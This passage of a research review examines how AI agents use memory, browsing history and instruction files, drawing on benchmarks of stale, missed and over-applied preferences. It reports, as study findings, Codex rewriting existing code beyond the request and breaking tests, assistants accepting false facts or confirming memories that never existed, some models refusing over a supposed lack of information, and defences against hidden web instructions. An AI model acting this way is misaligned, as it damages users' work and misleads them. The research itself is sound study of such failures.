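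CIPHER inserts its description of a user's preference into the prompt with an instruction that the preference "must be used when generating the response", but the description is one model's guess about why somebody changed a few sentences. A label such as "inferred from two edits in March" would add only a few tokens and give the model a reason to treat the preference more cautiously, though none of these experiments tested whether such a label has that effect.

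## How much do history and memory improve what users get?

OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's rebuilt memory scores better on the company's own tests, but independent results are more mixed. A user's history helps a lot with requests that nobody could fulfil without it, but agents still miss many preferences that the history reveals. In the one direct comparison with real users described below, people didn't clearly prefer the answers that used memory.

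When history doesn't help, the reason matters, because different problems need different fixes. Suppose a developer wants string identifiers and the agent returns numbers anyway:

| Cause | What happened | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Never stored | The memory system saved "check the identifier format" but not "use strings" | Recording different things |
| Stored but not retrieved | The note is in a file that the agent didn't open | Better search, or loading the note automatically |
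| Retrieved but not applied | The note was in the context window, and the agent still wrote numbers | A better model, or a prompt that draws attention to the note |

A bigger memory does nothing for an agent that already has the note and ignores it.

### Learning a favourite genre from clicks

*PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether web agents can act on preferences that appear only in a user's browsing history. A typical request is "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy". The agent gets no user profile, only what a memory system has extracted from a log of pages, clicks and typed text. To succeed, it must visit the right website, reach a suitable page and apply the right preference.

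The researchers had a language model browse live websites on behalf of 200 fictional users, with five to eight sessions for each preference. For example, one user might always browse mysteries but open a different book each time.

The table shows the percentage of these requests that agents fulfilled when only one website was involved. AWM and ReasoningBank are existing memory systems that help agents reuse methods from past tasks. PACMEM, the researchers' own system, stores records of individual sessions and separate descriptions of recurring preferences.

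| Model | No history | AWM | ReasoningBank | PACMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 32 | 56 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 22 | 26 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 32 | 47 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 14 | 26 | 41 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 8 | 17 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 28 | 46 | 54 |

The first column is near zero by design, since an agent without any history can't know which genre somebody usually enjoys. GPT-5.4-mini still reached an appropriate kind of page 80% of the time. Agents can therefore use browsing history, but it would add less to ordinary requests than these gains suggest, because a sensible default is often good enough. Requests involving two or three websites were much harder, and the best score with PACMEM was 26%.

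Yang and colleagues looked at why the existing systems failed. In one case, a user who had chosen the category "Moloco Ads" in four earlier sessions on the same site asked for an article in their area of interest. AWM turned those sessions into a reusable procedure for finding the blog and then clicking a category filter, but left the category as a placeholder. ReasoningBank generated advice about "specific product lines" without naming one. The agent received instructions for browsing the blog but had no record of which category the user liked.

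Both systems failed to store the preference, even though the raw log contained it. This is understandable, because they were designed to help agents complete tasks for anyone, and that purpose calls for leaving out the category.

PACMEM's failures, by contrast, apparently came mainly from agents not applying preferences they had. A language model reviewed the failures and judged that the agent had received adequate memory in 62% to 96% of them, depending on the agent's model. In those cases, the agent still didn't reach the right page.

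Another experiment in the paper complicates that conclusion. When the researchers gave agents the raw logs of the relevant sessions instead of PACMEM's notes, Qwen's success rate rose from 54% to 85% and Gemini's from 60% to 72%. If the notes had contained everything the agent needed, the logs shouldn't have helped this much. The logs also show which menus and filters the user clicked, so some apparent failures to apply a preference may come from details the notes left out.

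### A preference the model has already read

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark that gives the model the whole conversation as input, so the model doesn't have to retrieve preferences from storage. A user reveals a preference early in the conversation and later asks a question to which a generic answer would probably violate it. For example, someone who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers put unrelated conversation between the preference and the question.

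They also tried adding one sentence before the answer that reminded the model to consider the user's earlier preference, without restating it. The table shows how often the answers to restaurant questions followed the preference.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
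| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder raised o1-preview's score to 98% at both lengths, so the model must have been able to find the preference but hadn't applied it. Gemini had the same problem at 10 turns. At 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder didn't help Gemini, which suggests that it could no longer find the preference in such a long input, even though the text was in its context window.

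These models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The reminder also has a drawback. In the wider tests, prompts that drew attention to preferences led some models to invent preferences or refuse to answer because of a supposed lack of information.

### Newer models and longer histories

The PersonaMem benchmarks have moved towards more realistic histories. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced the first version, which has more than 180 interaction histories for 20 invented people whose preferences change over time. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) focuses on preferences that users imply but don't state. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the latest version, covers 200 users across social media, chatbots and a calendar, with histories that average about 400,000 tokens.

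The best overall score is 53.7%, for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Jiang and colleagues didn't test agents without any history, so this score can't show how much history helps. But they did compare several ways of giving GPT-5.5 access to it:

| | Full history | Written notes | Mem0 | Search with Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 53.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 53.2 |
| Answering a question for this user | 46.6 | 57.7 | 53.7 | 52.0 |
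| Finding a half-remembered post | 48.8 | 6.2 | 25.7 | 55.6 |
| Ranking posts the user might like | 33.4 | 29.8 | 25.8 | 35.3 |
| Average tokens per request | 417,000 | 5,300 | 3,600 | 132,000 |

The written notes are a profile the model compiles from the history. Mem0 is a commercial product that stores short facts and retrieves the most relevant ones.

For everyday personal answers, a short profile did better than the full history and used about one-eightieth of the tokens. The same profile was nearly useless for finding a particular post, because it had dropped the details. An agent that needs to know both a user's broad tastes and exact precedents would probably do best with a short profile and a way to search the original records.

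The failures had several causes. When GPT-5.5 had the full history, 18% of its failures came from overlooking evidence in its input. Information that the system hadn't stored or hadn't retrieved caused 22% of failures with written notes and 23% with Mem0, but the researchers don't separate storage from retrieval failures. In many of the remaining failures, the system applied information badly, for example by finding plausible options but ranking the wrong one first.

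Doing this unprompted is even harder. In *MemoProAgent* (2026), a model watches what a user is doing and decides when to offer help based on their history. Without that history, no model got more than 0.6% of cases completely right. With the full history in its input, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, reached 6.1%. GPT-5.3-Chat brought up related information in 84% of cases, but it was poor at judging when to help and offered it at almost every opportunity.

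### Preferences with no past

Sometimes the user has not yet formed a preference that an agent could store. Someone buying their first hiking boots may not know that lug depth, the depth of the tread, affects which terrain they can walk on. They can't answer a question about it, and their past purchases won't contain the answer. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that people form many preferences only during the conversation, as they learn about the options.

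The COPREF model divides product features by what a person needs before forming a preference. For some features, such as price, a question is enough. For others, the person needs to see examples or hear a technical explanation. In a study of 25 people choosing a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation.

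The researchers turned this model into a shopping benchmark. Each simulated shopper is based on a real customer, and the target is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one using only the preferences they have formed so far.

Saracay and colleagues tried two changes. In one, the agent could see the shopper's purchases or ratings. In the other, the software replaced the agent's item descriptions in the conversation with ones that covered every feature in the catalogue. The table shows how often the shopper ended up with the target item.

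| Model and products | Neither change | With user history | With full descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini, clothes | 42% | 34% | 48% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, films | 46% | 24% | 63% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, books | 20% | 14% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120b, clothes | 26% | 18% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b, films | 23% | 16% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-120b, books | 8% | 6% | 12% |

The paper describes the gains from history as minimal, but success was lower with history in all six comparisons. Each percentage comes from 100 shoppers, so most of these drops could be due to chance, though chance is unlikely to explain the drop for gpt-4.1-mini on films. Full descriptions helped in every comparison.

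The way the researchers built the shoppers helps explain this. They treated a feature as easy to ask about if the customer's purchases showed a clear leaning towards it. The features that needed examples or explanations mostly lacked such a leaning, so history was least informative about the preferences the agent most needed to draw out. Full descriptions, however, showed shoppers features they hadn't yet considered.

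This doesn't explain why history would make things worse. The agents may have relied on the history and taught the shopper less. For clothes, gpt-4.1-mini's shoppers had formed 54% of their possible preferences by the end of an ordinary conversation, but 37% when the agent had their history.

*ACCORD* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of missing preference in simulated shopping and travel booking. Its results suggest where memory could help, but they don't measure the benefit because the simulations supply no user history. The table gives scores out of 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested.

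| Preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld until the agent asks | A shoe size | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | Prefers a non-GMO product but could accept another | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unavailable, with a fallback | Wants strawberry but would settle for vanilla | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered by new information | Wants carbon-fibre plates after hearing that a shoe has them | 0.23 | 0.65 |

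The scores for flexible preferences look high partly because the agent gets some credit even for preferences it doesn't meet. Claude satisfied every preference in only 26% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. Prompting models to consider what they didn't know about the user did not consistently improve results.

In shopping, agents do worst on the kind of preference that memory is least able to supply, a preference for something the user has never heard of. History can't contain a wish for carbon-fibre plates in running shoes from someone who doesn't know they exist. It might show that someone likes strawberry, but it is less likely to show what they would accept instead. A stored shoe size would save the user a question, but agents already do fairly well on withheld preferences by asking.

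### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all of these results depend on simulated users or synthetic histories, which give researchers a known correct answer that they can't get from real people. Yang and colleagues could tell that AWM had lost a preference because they had put it into the history themselves. They also checked that their histories resemble real browsing in some ways. The median session has 9 events, compared with 8 in a large set of real shopping sessions, and users return to pages at similar rates.

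These histories resemble real browsing in length and rhythm, but their content is less realistic because each user has one stable preference of each kind. A real person may like mysteries on holiday and history at home. Scores on such data can therefore show that an agent fails even in an easy case, but not how often it would succeed with real people.

*PersonaMem-v3* combines real and synthetic data. Its activity data comes from real social media users, but the source dataset pools about ten people with similar interests and resamples their actions to protect their privacy. A language model then adds a biography, private messages and other details. The correct answers in the post-ranking task come from the activity data, so this task comes closer than most to testing whether a system can predict what someone would actually do. None of the eight set-ups scored above 36 on the task.

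*RealCompanion* (2026) uses real long-term conversations. It criticizes earlier benchmarks for using written descriptions instead of real people, invented questions instead of real moments when memory matters, and a model's judgment instead of the user's. On its test of recalling the user's state, models scored close to chance with every memory set-up.

Simulated reactions are even less reliable than simulated histories because they depend on which model plays the user. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), simulated users sometimes asked how an assistant with memory knew something about them. GPT-6.1 Sol asked this in 9.4% of its messages as the user, compared with 3.4% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% for OSim-8B. A developer testing whether people find memory intrusive could therefore get different answers from different simulators.

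Studies with real users avoid this problem, but few of them compare memory with no memory. *MemUse* (2026) followed people for four months and randomly assigned their 1,872 sessions to seven kinds of memory. All seven included at least a summary of earlier conversations, so the study can't measure how much memory helps compared with having none.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does make that comparison. The researchers had 87 people extract a profile and past questions from their own ChatGPT accounts. For each question, a model wrote one answer using memories retrieved from the profile and another without them. Participants then chose between the two, and the researchers varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories:

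| Instruction to the model | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use them where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use them whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

The result also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it by 60% to 31%.

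These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers selected the 15 pairs per person in which memory had changed the answer most. The choices were also somewhat inconsistent, as ten participants who repeated some of them three days later favoured the same answer 68% of the time. Even so, this is the most direct evidence here about what users get from memory, and it shows no clear overall benefit. None of the three causes fully explains this, because when people preferred the other answer, the system had often stored, retrieved and used the information.

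The study also gives a reason to be careful with automatic scoring. Among pairs where participants had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, judging with access to the same memories, chose it 67% of the time. This difference matters more when a judge has to decide whether using a preference improved the answer than when it checks whether the agent applied a known preference, as in *PERSONATRAIL*. The *PERSONATRAIL* judge agreed with human reviewers in 88% of cases.

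## What happens when a recorded preference is out of date?

A stale preference is one that was correct when recorded but no longer holds. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI tool that gathered research on AI and education to bring back only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful material then started to appear as preprints and white papers from AI companies, and for months the tool filtered it out without reporting an error. Colleagues kept emailing papers the tool should have found, and Illingworth eventually read the memory file and found the old rule.

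The tool had stored, found and applied the preference, so better storage or search wouldn't have helped. Outdated preferences matter more when an agent follows its records more reliably.

### Instruction files that nobody updates

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* cites two statistics on how common the problem is: 73.8% of AI configuration files in 441 company repositories were never modified, and 23.0% of 356 public repositories had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. Neither statistic measures how often a recorded preference is out of date.

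*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied private repositories from 27 companies. Only 217 of the 441 repositories contained any AI configuration, and the files included tool settings, agent definitions and reusable commands as well as written instructions. The study tracked changes over about 14 months, so some of the files were probably quite new when it ended. A file that nobody has changed may also still be correct.

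Other studies found lower rates of updating. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 58% of 6,145 agent configuration files had exactly one commit, though the median file was only four months old. In an earlier sample of 155 `AGENTS.md` files, *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that half had never changed. Instructions in popular projects seem more likely to be updated. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories, found that developers had edited four in five sets of instructions after creating them, as cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026).

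Active projects can also have neglected AGENTS.md files. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found 24 files with only one commit, though developers had kept committing other changes to every one of those projects.

The 23.0% figure comes from Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*. They used an existing tool for checking README files, which works in three steps:

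1. Extract everything in the instruction file that looks like the name of a function, file or other piece of code.
2. Keep the names that appeared in the source code when somebody first committed the instruction file.
3. Flag any that no longer appear there.

The tool flagged 230 of 18,048 references, spread over 82 repositories. In one repository, `AGENTS.md` mentioned a conversion script that developers had since removed. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and found that 32 were outdated, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. The method also misses references that developers added in later edits. Treude and Baltes therefore call their figure a "feasibility signal" rather than a precise estimate.

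A checker like this can find a deleted script, but it would miss most outdated preferences. Suppose a team switches from `print()` to a logging library for progress messages but leaves "Use `print()` for progress messages" in its instruction file. The checker would not flag the instruction, because `print` is still a valid Python function and probably still appears somewhere in the code.

Instructions for agents can go out of date even in well-maintained projects. After Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, one of its instruction files still listed version 18 for 13 days. In OpenAI's Codex repository, an `AGENTS.md` file included, for 24 days, an instruction to update a document that had already been deleted.

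### Outdated facts tend to cause errors

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents handled three outdated lines from real projects: a command for running tests in a folder that had moved, the old location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. Agents fixed bugs in those projects with the outdated line left as it was, corrected or removed. The study used 22 tasks and two models, for a total of 732 runs.

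Whether agents used an outdated line depended mostly on the task. They ran the old test command in 78 of 80 runs to test their fix. They followed the old procedure in about two-thirds of runs. They never went to the old code location, because none of the tasks required it.

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a benchmark that counts only solved tasks would show no harm. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about two more tool calls per run with the old test command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. In 19 of its 40 runs with the old command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. Agents had shortened the output with a second command, and the shell reported that second command's success. The researchers detected no extra work from the other two lines.

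None of the agents corrected the instruction file, even when they noticed other outdated parts of it, so the next session would start with the same wrong command. Correcting the command removed the wasted work. Deleting it helped less, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests and used as many tool calls as with the old command.

These three lines gave locations that did not match the repository. An agent that runs tests in a missing folder gets an error or an empty result, then searches for the right folder. A stale preference seldom produces such a signal. For example, an agent that uses `print()` in a project full of logging calls gets no error message, because `print()` still works.

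### A written standard against working code

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, tested what agents do when a written rule conflicts with the existing code. They put ten engineering rules in a file and wrote the starting code so that it contradicted either four or all ten of them. For example, the file might require amounts of money in whole cents while the code used decimal fractions. The agents received tasks one at a time, so they couldn't write one template for all of them.

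In all 39 trials, across two agent programs, the agents followed the written standard on every contested decision. They did so both when the standard was sensible and the code was bad, and when the researchers reversed the two. In the reversed trials, the agents weren't just writing good code, since they used decimal fractions for money and ignored time zones because the file required it, although the code beside it handled both properly.

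The researchers then compared a correct standard, an outdated one and no standard. They ran ten trials for each condition, which produced 3,385 scored decisions in total.

| What the agent had | Decisions made the better way |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the good code | 100% |
| The good code alone | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse form | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. That follows when all the file's contested rules are wrong, as they were in their study. A real instruction file is more likely to have a few bad lines among many good ones, and deleting it would also remove rules that agents still need. Mehtiyev and colleagues' results suggest correcting the bad line when somebody knows the right answer.

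The middle row is surprisingly low compared with the near-perfect imitation in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Much of the difference may be because they told their agents to follow the existing code. Without that instruction, the models often wrote code their usual way even when there was good code nearby.

### Forty projects and one added sentence

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* extends this work to the files that agent software loads automatically, and tests a remedy. The researchers built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Implementing each feature involved four or five choices, such as whether to use `print` or logging, or how to signal an error. For each choice, the code consistently followed one convention and the instruction file required another. The projects covered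 16 kinds of choice. Each convention was the code's in some projects and the instruction file's in others, so a model's general preference for logging, for example, couldn't explain the results.

Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) each did every project four times, for a total of 320 runs. They did each project twice in its original form, then twice with a sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of a user's projects. The added sentence tells the agent that when documentation and code disagree, it should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and list each inconsistency in its final reply.

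Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. With the sentence, 91.4% followed the code. The table shows each agent's results with and without the sentence.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the existing code | 7.5% → 94.4% | 0.8% → 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 → 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 → 80 of 80 |
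| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 → 0 | 20 of 80 → 0 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 100% → 100% | 79% → 100% |

Claude Code reported the conflict in all but one of its original runs, yet 86% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. In one reply, it listed four existing modules and said their conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", treating the code as the part that was wrong. A user who reads such a reply at least learns that something needs fixing. Codex almost never mentioned the conflict, so its users would have had to find it themselves.

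Codex also did more damage. In 20 of its 80 original runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. When the researchers restored the project's original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, Codex replaced a type called `Column` with plain text constants, and the original tests could no longer load.

Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to store money and how to handle configuration, but in Mohammadi and colleagues' trials, agents always followed the standard on money. It isn't clear why the results differ, because the studies used different models and set-ups.

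### Does the file win because it arrives as an instruction?

The researchers attribute their results to how each source reaches the model. The instruction file arrives in a user message, and the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that hidden text in a web page can't take control of an agent. The model therefore treats an outdated line in `CLAUDE.md` as an instruction and the current code only as information. On this account, the added sentence works because it makes following the code an instruction too.

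Claude Code also introduces the file with an emphatic instruction to follow it exactly. Codex adds no such instruction and followed the file even more often, so the instruction isn't necessary for the effect.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A clear sentence about this kind of conflict would probably change the agents' behaviour whatever the reason for their original choice. For example, they may find an explicit rule easier to apply than a pattern spread over several files. A more direct test would be to deliver the same outdated rule as tool output and check whether agents still follow it.

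Mohammadi and colleagues' study comes close to that test. Their standard was in a file called `STYLE.md`, which agent software doesn't normally load automatically, so the agents presumably opened it with a tool, just as they opened the code. They still followed the standard every time. However, the tasks apparently told the agents to reread the standard, which could have given it the authority of an instruction. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open.

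### When the code is out of date instead

The instruction file was out of date in all 40 projects, so the added sentence was always right and the experiment couldn't show what happens when it is wrong.

Suppose the team with the endpoint project decides to move to string identifiers. Somebody adds "Use string identifiers" to `AGENTS.md`, but the six existing handlers still return numbers. A developer then asks for a new endpoint, and their personal file contains the instruction to follow the code when it disagrees with the documentation. The agent therefore returns a number, even though the new rule was meant to change what the old code does. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, agents correctly followed a written rule over six existing files in almost every run.

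An agent that reads only the current files can't tell whether the instruction or the code is stale, since in both cases one line requires strings and six handlers return numbers. If agents behave the same way in both cases, the measured rates roughly show when the sentence helps. Adding it raises the rate of correct choices from about 4% to about 91% when the instruction file is stale, but lowers it from about 90% to at most 9% when the code is. The sentence therefore improves the average only if the file is stale in more than about half of a project's conflicts.

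That is likely in a project where nobody has touched the file for a year, and unlikely in the first weeks of a migration. A user who works on both kinds of project would do better to include the sentence only where the file has gone untouched for a long time. The request to list inconsistencies is useful in both, because it lets a person decide which source to correct.

The researchers also suggest training models to separate rules from descriptions. An agent can check the code to see whether a description such as "We use `print()` for progress messages" is true, but the code can't disprove a rule such as "Run the tests before you commit." Separating the two is difficult because developers often write descriptions as commands. "Use `print()` for progress messages" could be a record of what the team did last year or a decision about what it should do from now on.

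The project's Git history often contains the missing evidence. The line is probably stale if the handlers changed after it was written, and probably a new decision if it is newer than all of them. Telling agents to compare those dates seems promising, though none of these experiments tried it. Teams can also remove the ambiguity by stating in each new rule that it applies to new endpoints even where existing ones differ.

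### When a person changes

A personal assistant usually has nothing like a codebase to check its memories against. Some notes expire on a known date, such as a note about a trip that has since ended, which OpenAI uses in its test of whether memories stay current. Most preferences have no such date, so the assistant depends on the user to reveal that they have changed.

Models make mistakes even in the easiest case, when the user says that a preference has changed. In one set of 600 artificial dialogues in *When Context Changes* (2026), the user explicitly replaced an earlier preference and then talked about other things. The answers gave the current preference in 396 cases and the old one in 82.

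*HorizonBench* (2026) used multiple-choice questions and much longer histories to test models on preferences that had changed and ones that hadn't. All 25 models did worse on the changed preferences, though only by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they got a question wrong, they chose the old preference 29% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected from picking randomly among the four wrong answers. Ten of the models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, so most of their errors probably had causes other than the outdated preference.

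People often don't say when their preferences change. Suppose a user has asked for meetings at eight in the morning and later mentions that they now take their daughter to school at that time. They haven't withdrawn the preference, but a human assistant would stop booking meetings at eight.

A December 2026 paper tested nine models on 27,720 items to see whether they handle preference changes that are implied rather than stated. According to Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an AI-written commentary on the paper, accuracy was nearly perfect when users said that a preference had changed. When an event only implied the change, accuracy ranged from 2.2% to 13.3%. Humans scored 93.3% on the same questions.

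The models scored below chance, which suggests they were systematically choosing the old preference rather than being confused about what the user wanted. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the models had lost track of the information in a long input, and found that giving them more computation to reason with didn't solve the problem. Some models correctly worked out in their reasoning what the event meant for the user, but they were no more likely to act on it than models that hadn't.

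Accuracy rose by 52 points when the researchers presented the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation. In an evaluation, a model may treat the user's first statement as the specification and everything after it as background. Assistants mostly work in ordinary conversations, so the lowest scores probably exaggerate how often they miss a change in preference in practice.

But the conversational framing also led assistants to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. An assistant that drops the eight o'clock rule after hearing about the school run may also drop it after a remark unrelated to meetings. According to Barlark, the paper found no remedy that fixed one error without increasing the other.

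*BlindToChange* (Pruthi, 2026) found a related weakness with facts about the world. Agents with web search had to make recommendations after a recent event had ruled out an obvious choice, such as a museum that had temporarily closed. They scored up to 27.5 points lower when the request didn't mention the event than when a question asked about it directly. In more than half of the failures, the agents never searched to see whether the relevant fact had changed. Telling an agent to check whether its information is current could help here, but it would help less when a model recognizes the change and still acts on the old preference.

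Treating every new signal as a changed preference would also be a mistake, because people are inconsistent even when nothing has happened. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Nandi, 2026) examines the question financial advisers ask about how much risk a client will accept. In a national US panel, 41% of households gave a different answer two years later. Some had presumably changed their minds. But in a laboratory study, a third of people changed their answer by two or more points on a 0-to-10 scale after only six months, and Nandi treats much of this variation as unreliable measurement.

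Nandi gave seven models the profiles of 800 real households and varied only the answer about risk. Changing that answer moved the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points. Telling the models that such answers are unreliable made some models' recommendations more stable, but it also moved the recommendations for cautious clients towards a generic portfolio. With the warning, the models recommended 22% stocks to clients unwilling to take any risk, compared with 4% without it. Labelling a memory as possibly out of date could similarly lead the assistant to replace the user's preference with an average person's.

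Asking the client worked better. In a scripted test, the client gave a new answer that was a mistake, and the adviser asked one clarifying question before making a recommendation. After the client corrected the answer, the average swing in the advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When clients confirmed that their attitude to risk had changed, the advice still changed with it.

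## When is a correct preference applied where it does not belong?

Over-application is the use of a correct preference in a situation it does not cover. For example, a user who often talks about cooking asks an assistant how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and the assistant explains the two protocols as two ways of running a kitchen. In another case, a developer chooses string identifiers for one project because its phone app needs them, but records the choice in the personal instruction file that applies to all their projects. An agent then uses string identifiers in an internal tool, where no app will read them.

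The notes in these cases are accurate and current, so checking for outdated notes won't help. Deleting the note about cooking would fix the answer about web protocols but make the next recipe suggestion worse. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang and colleagues also test for two related faults: returning to the same preference until the user tires of it, and bringing up private information in the wrong setting.

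### How an unrelated preference gets into an answer

To be misapplied, a preference first has to reach the model. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, judging by extracted system prompts, commercial assistants usually seem to add the same list of memories to every conversation. Other systems search for memories that resemble the request, so they tend to pick ones on a similar subject.

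A stored preference shouldn't affect an answer just because it is about the same subject as the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for music to help them sleep. The search finds the preference because both are about music, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

Models also tend to repeat words and themes from their context. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, Feng and colleagues found that an irrelevant preference made words such as "lively" and "reunion" more probable, which pushed the suggestions towards a party. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured attention, roughly how much weight a model gives each piece of text as it writes. After correction for length, the memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question.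 Removing the memories changes the answer, so they do affect it, which attention alone doesn't prove.

### Irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy

Hu and colleagues compared six models with and without memory on 1,700 test cases, built from the long-term conversations of 20 people. The question about HTTP is one of them. The benchmark covers three kinds of failure:

- **Irrelevance:** the answer brings in personal details that the question doesn't call for. Some questions are unrelated to the user's interests, and others are "bait" that resembles an interest without being about the user.
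- **Repetition:** the answers to different questions about an interest are too much alike. The score is one minus the average similarity between answers.
- **Sycophancy:** the assistant accepts a false fact, takes the user's side in a moral dispute regardless of the circumstances, or confirms a shared memory that doesn't exist.

The table shows some of GPT-4o-mini's scores (higher is better). RAG is a plain search over past conversations, and the other three systems turn conversations into notes, summaries or profiles.

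| Memory | Unrelated questions | Bait | Repetition | False facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| RAG | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 38.6 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 39.2 | 41.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 40.5 |

Every combination of model and memory system scored lower than the same model without memory, by 26.2% to 61.1%. These drops exaggerate the overall harm because the benchmark leaves out requests that memory helps with. A model without memory can't mention the user's cooking, so it automatically gets a nearly perfect score on irrelevance. Some repetition is also desirable, since a vegetarian's dinner suggestions should all be vegetarian.

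Hu and colleagues also found that more elaborate memory systems did worse than RAG. RAG was about as bad as the others on false facts, and with Qwen3-32B it was the most repetitive system, but the others used irrelevant memories more, which accounts for most of the difference. One possible explanation is that a summary such as "passionate about cooking" seems to fit more requests than a remark from one conversation does. A developer who chose a system for its recall could easily miss the problem, because on a separate recall test with GPT-4o-mini, the more elaborate MemOS scored 78 and RAG scored 49.

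### What the request says about the preference

To decide when a preference should count, Feng and colleagues start from the way people talk. Speakers leave out what they expect the listener to fill in, so a short request may rely on a known preference or have nothing to do with it. The assistant can work out which by considering what the user would have said in each case. If $q$ is the request, $m$ the stored preferences and $i$ a possible intention, then

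$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P_{\text{user}}(q \mid i, m)\; P(i \mid m)$$

The last term is how plausible the intention is for this user before they say anything. The term before it is how likely they would be to express that intention with this request. For the user who can't sleep, the preference makes "play something with a strong rhythm" a plausible intention before the request. But someone who wanted that would be unlikely to ask for help sleeping, so the request makes the intention unlikely. The same reasoning applies to Alice's intact vase, except that the evidence there is the state of the room rather than what the user said.

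In the RPEval benchmark, the correct way for an assistant to treat a preference may be to ignore it, let it support a more general answer, or let it dominate the answer. The table shows how often people and models chose the right treatment for a single preference.

| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
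| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

The prompt told the models to judge whether each preference applied, so a missing instruction does not explain these low scores. When given several preferences at once, people classified all of them correctly in 73% of cases, while the models did so in 2% to 6%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The table only partly supports this, because the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst. The correct answers are also partly a matter of judgment, since people disagreed with the benchmark on about one in seven of the preferences it classifies as irrelevant.

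### One preference in two situations

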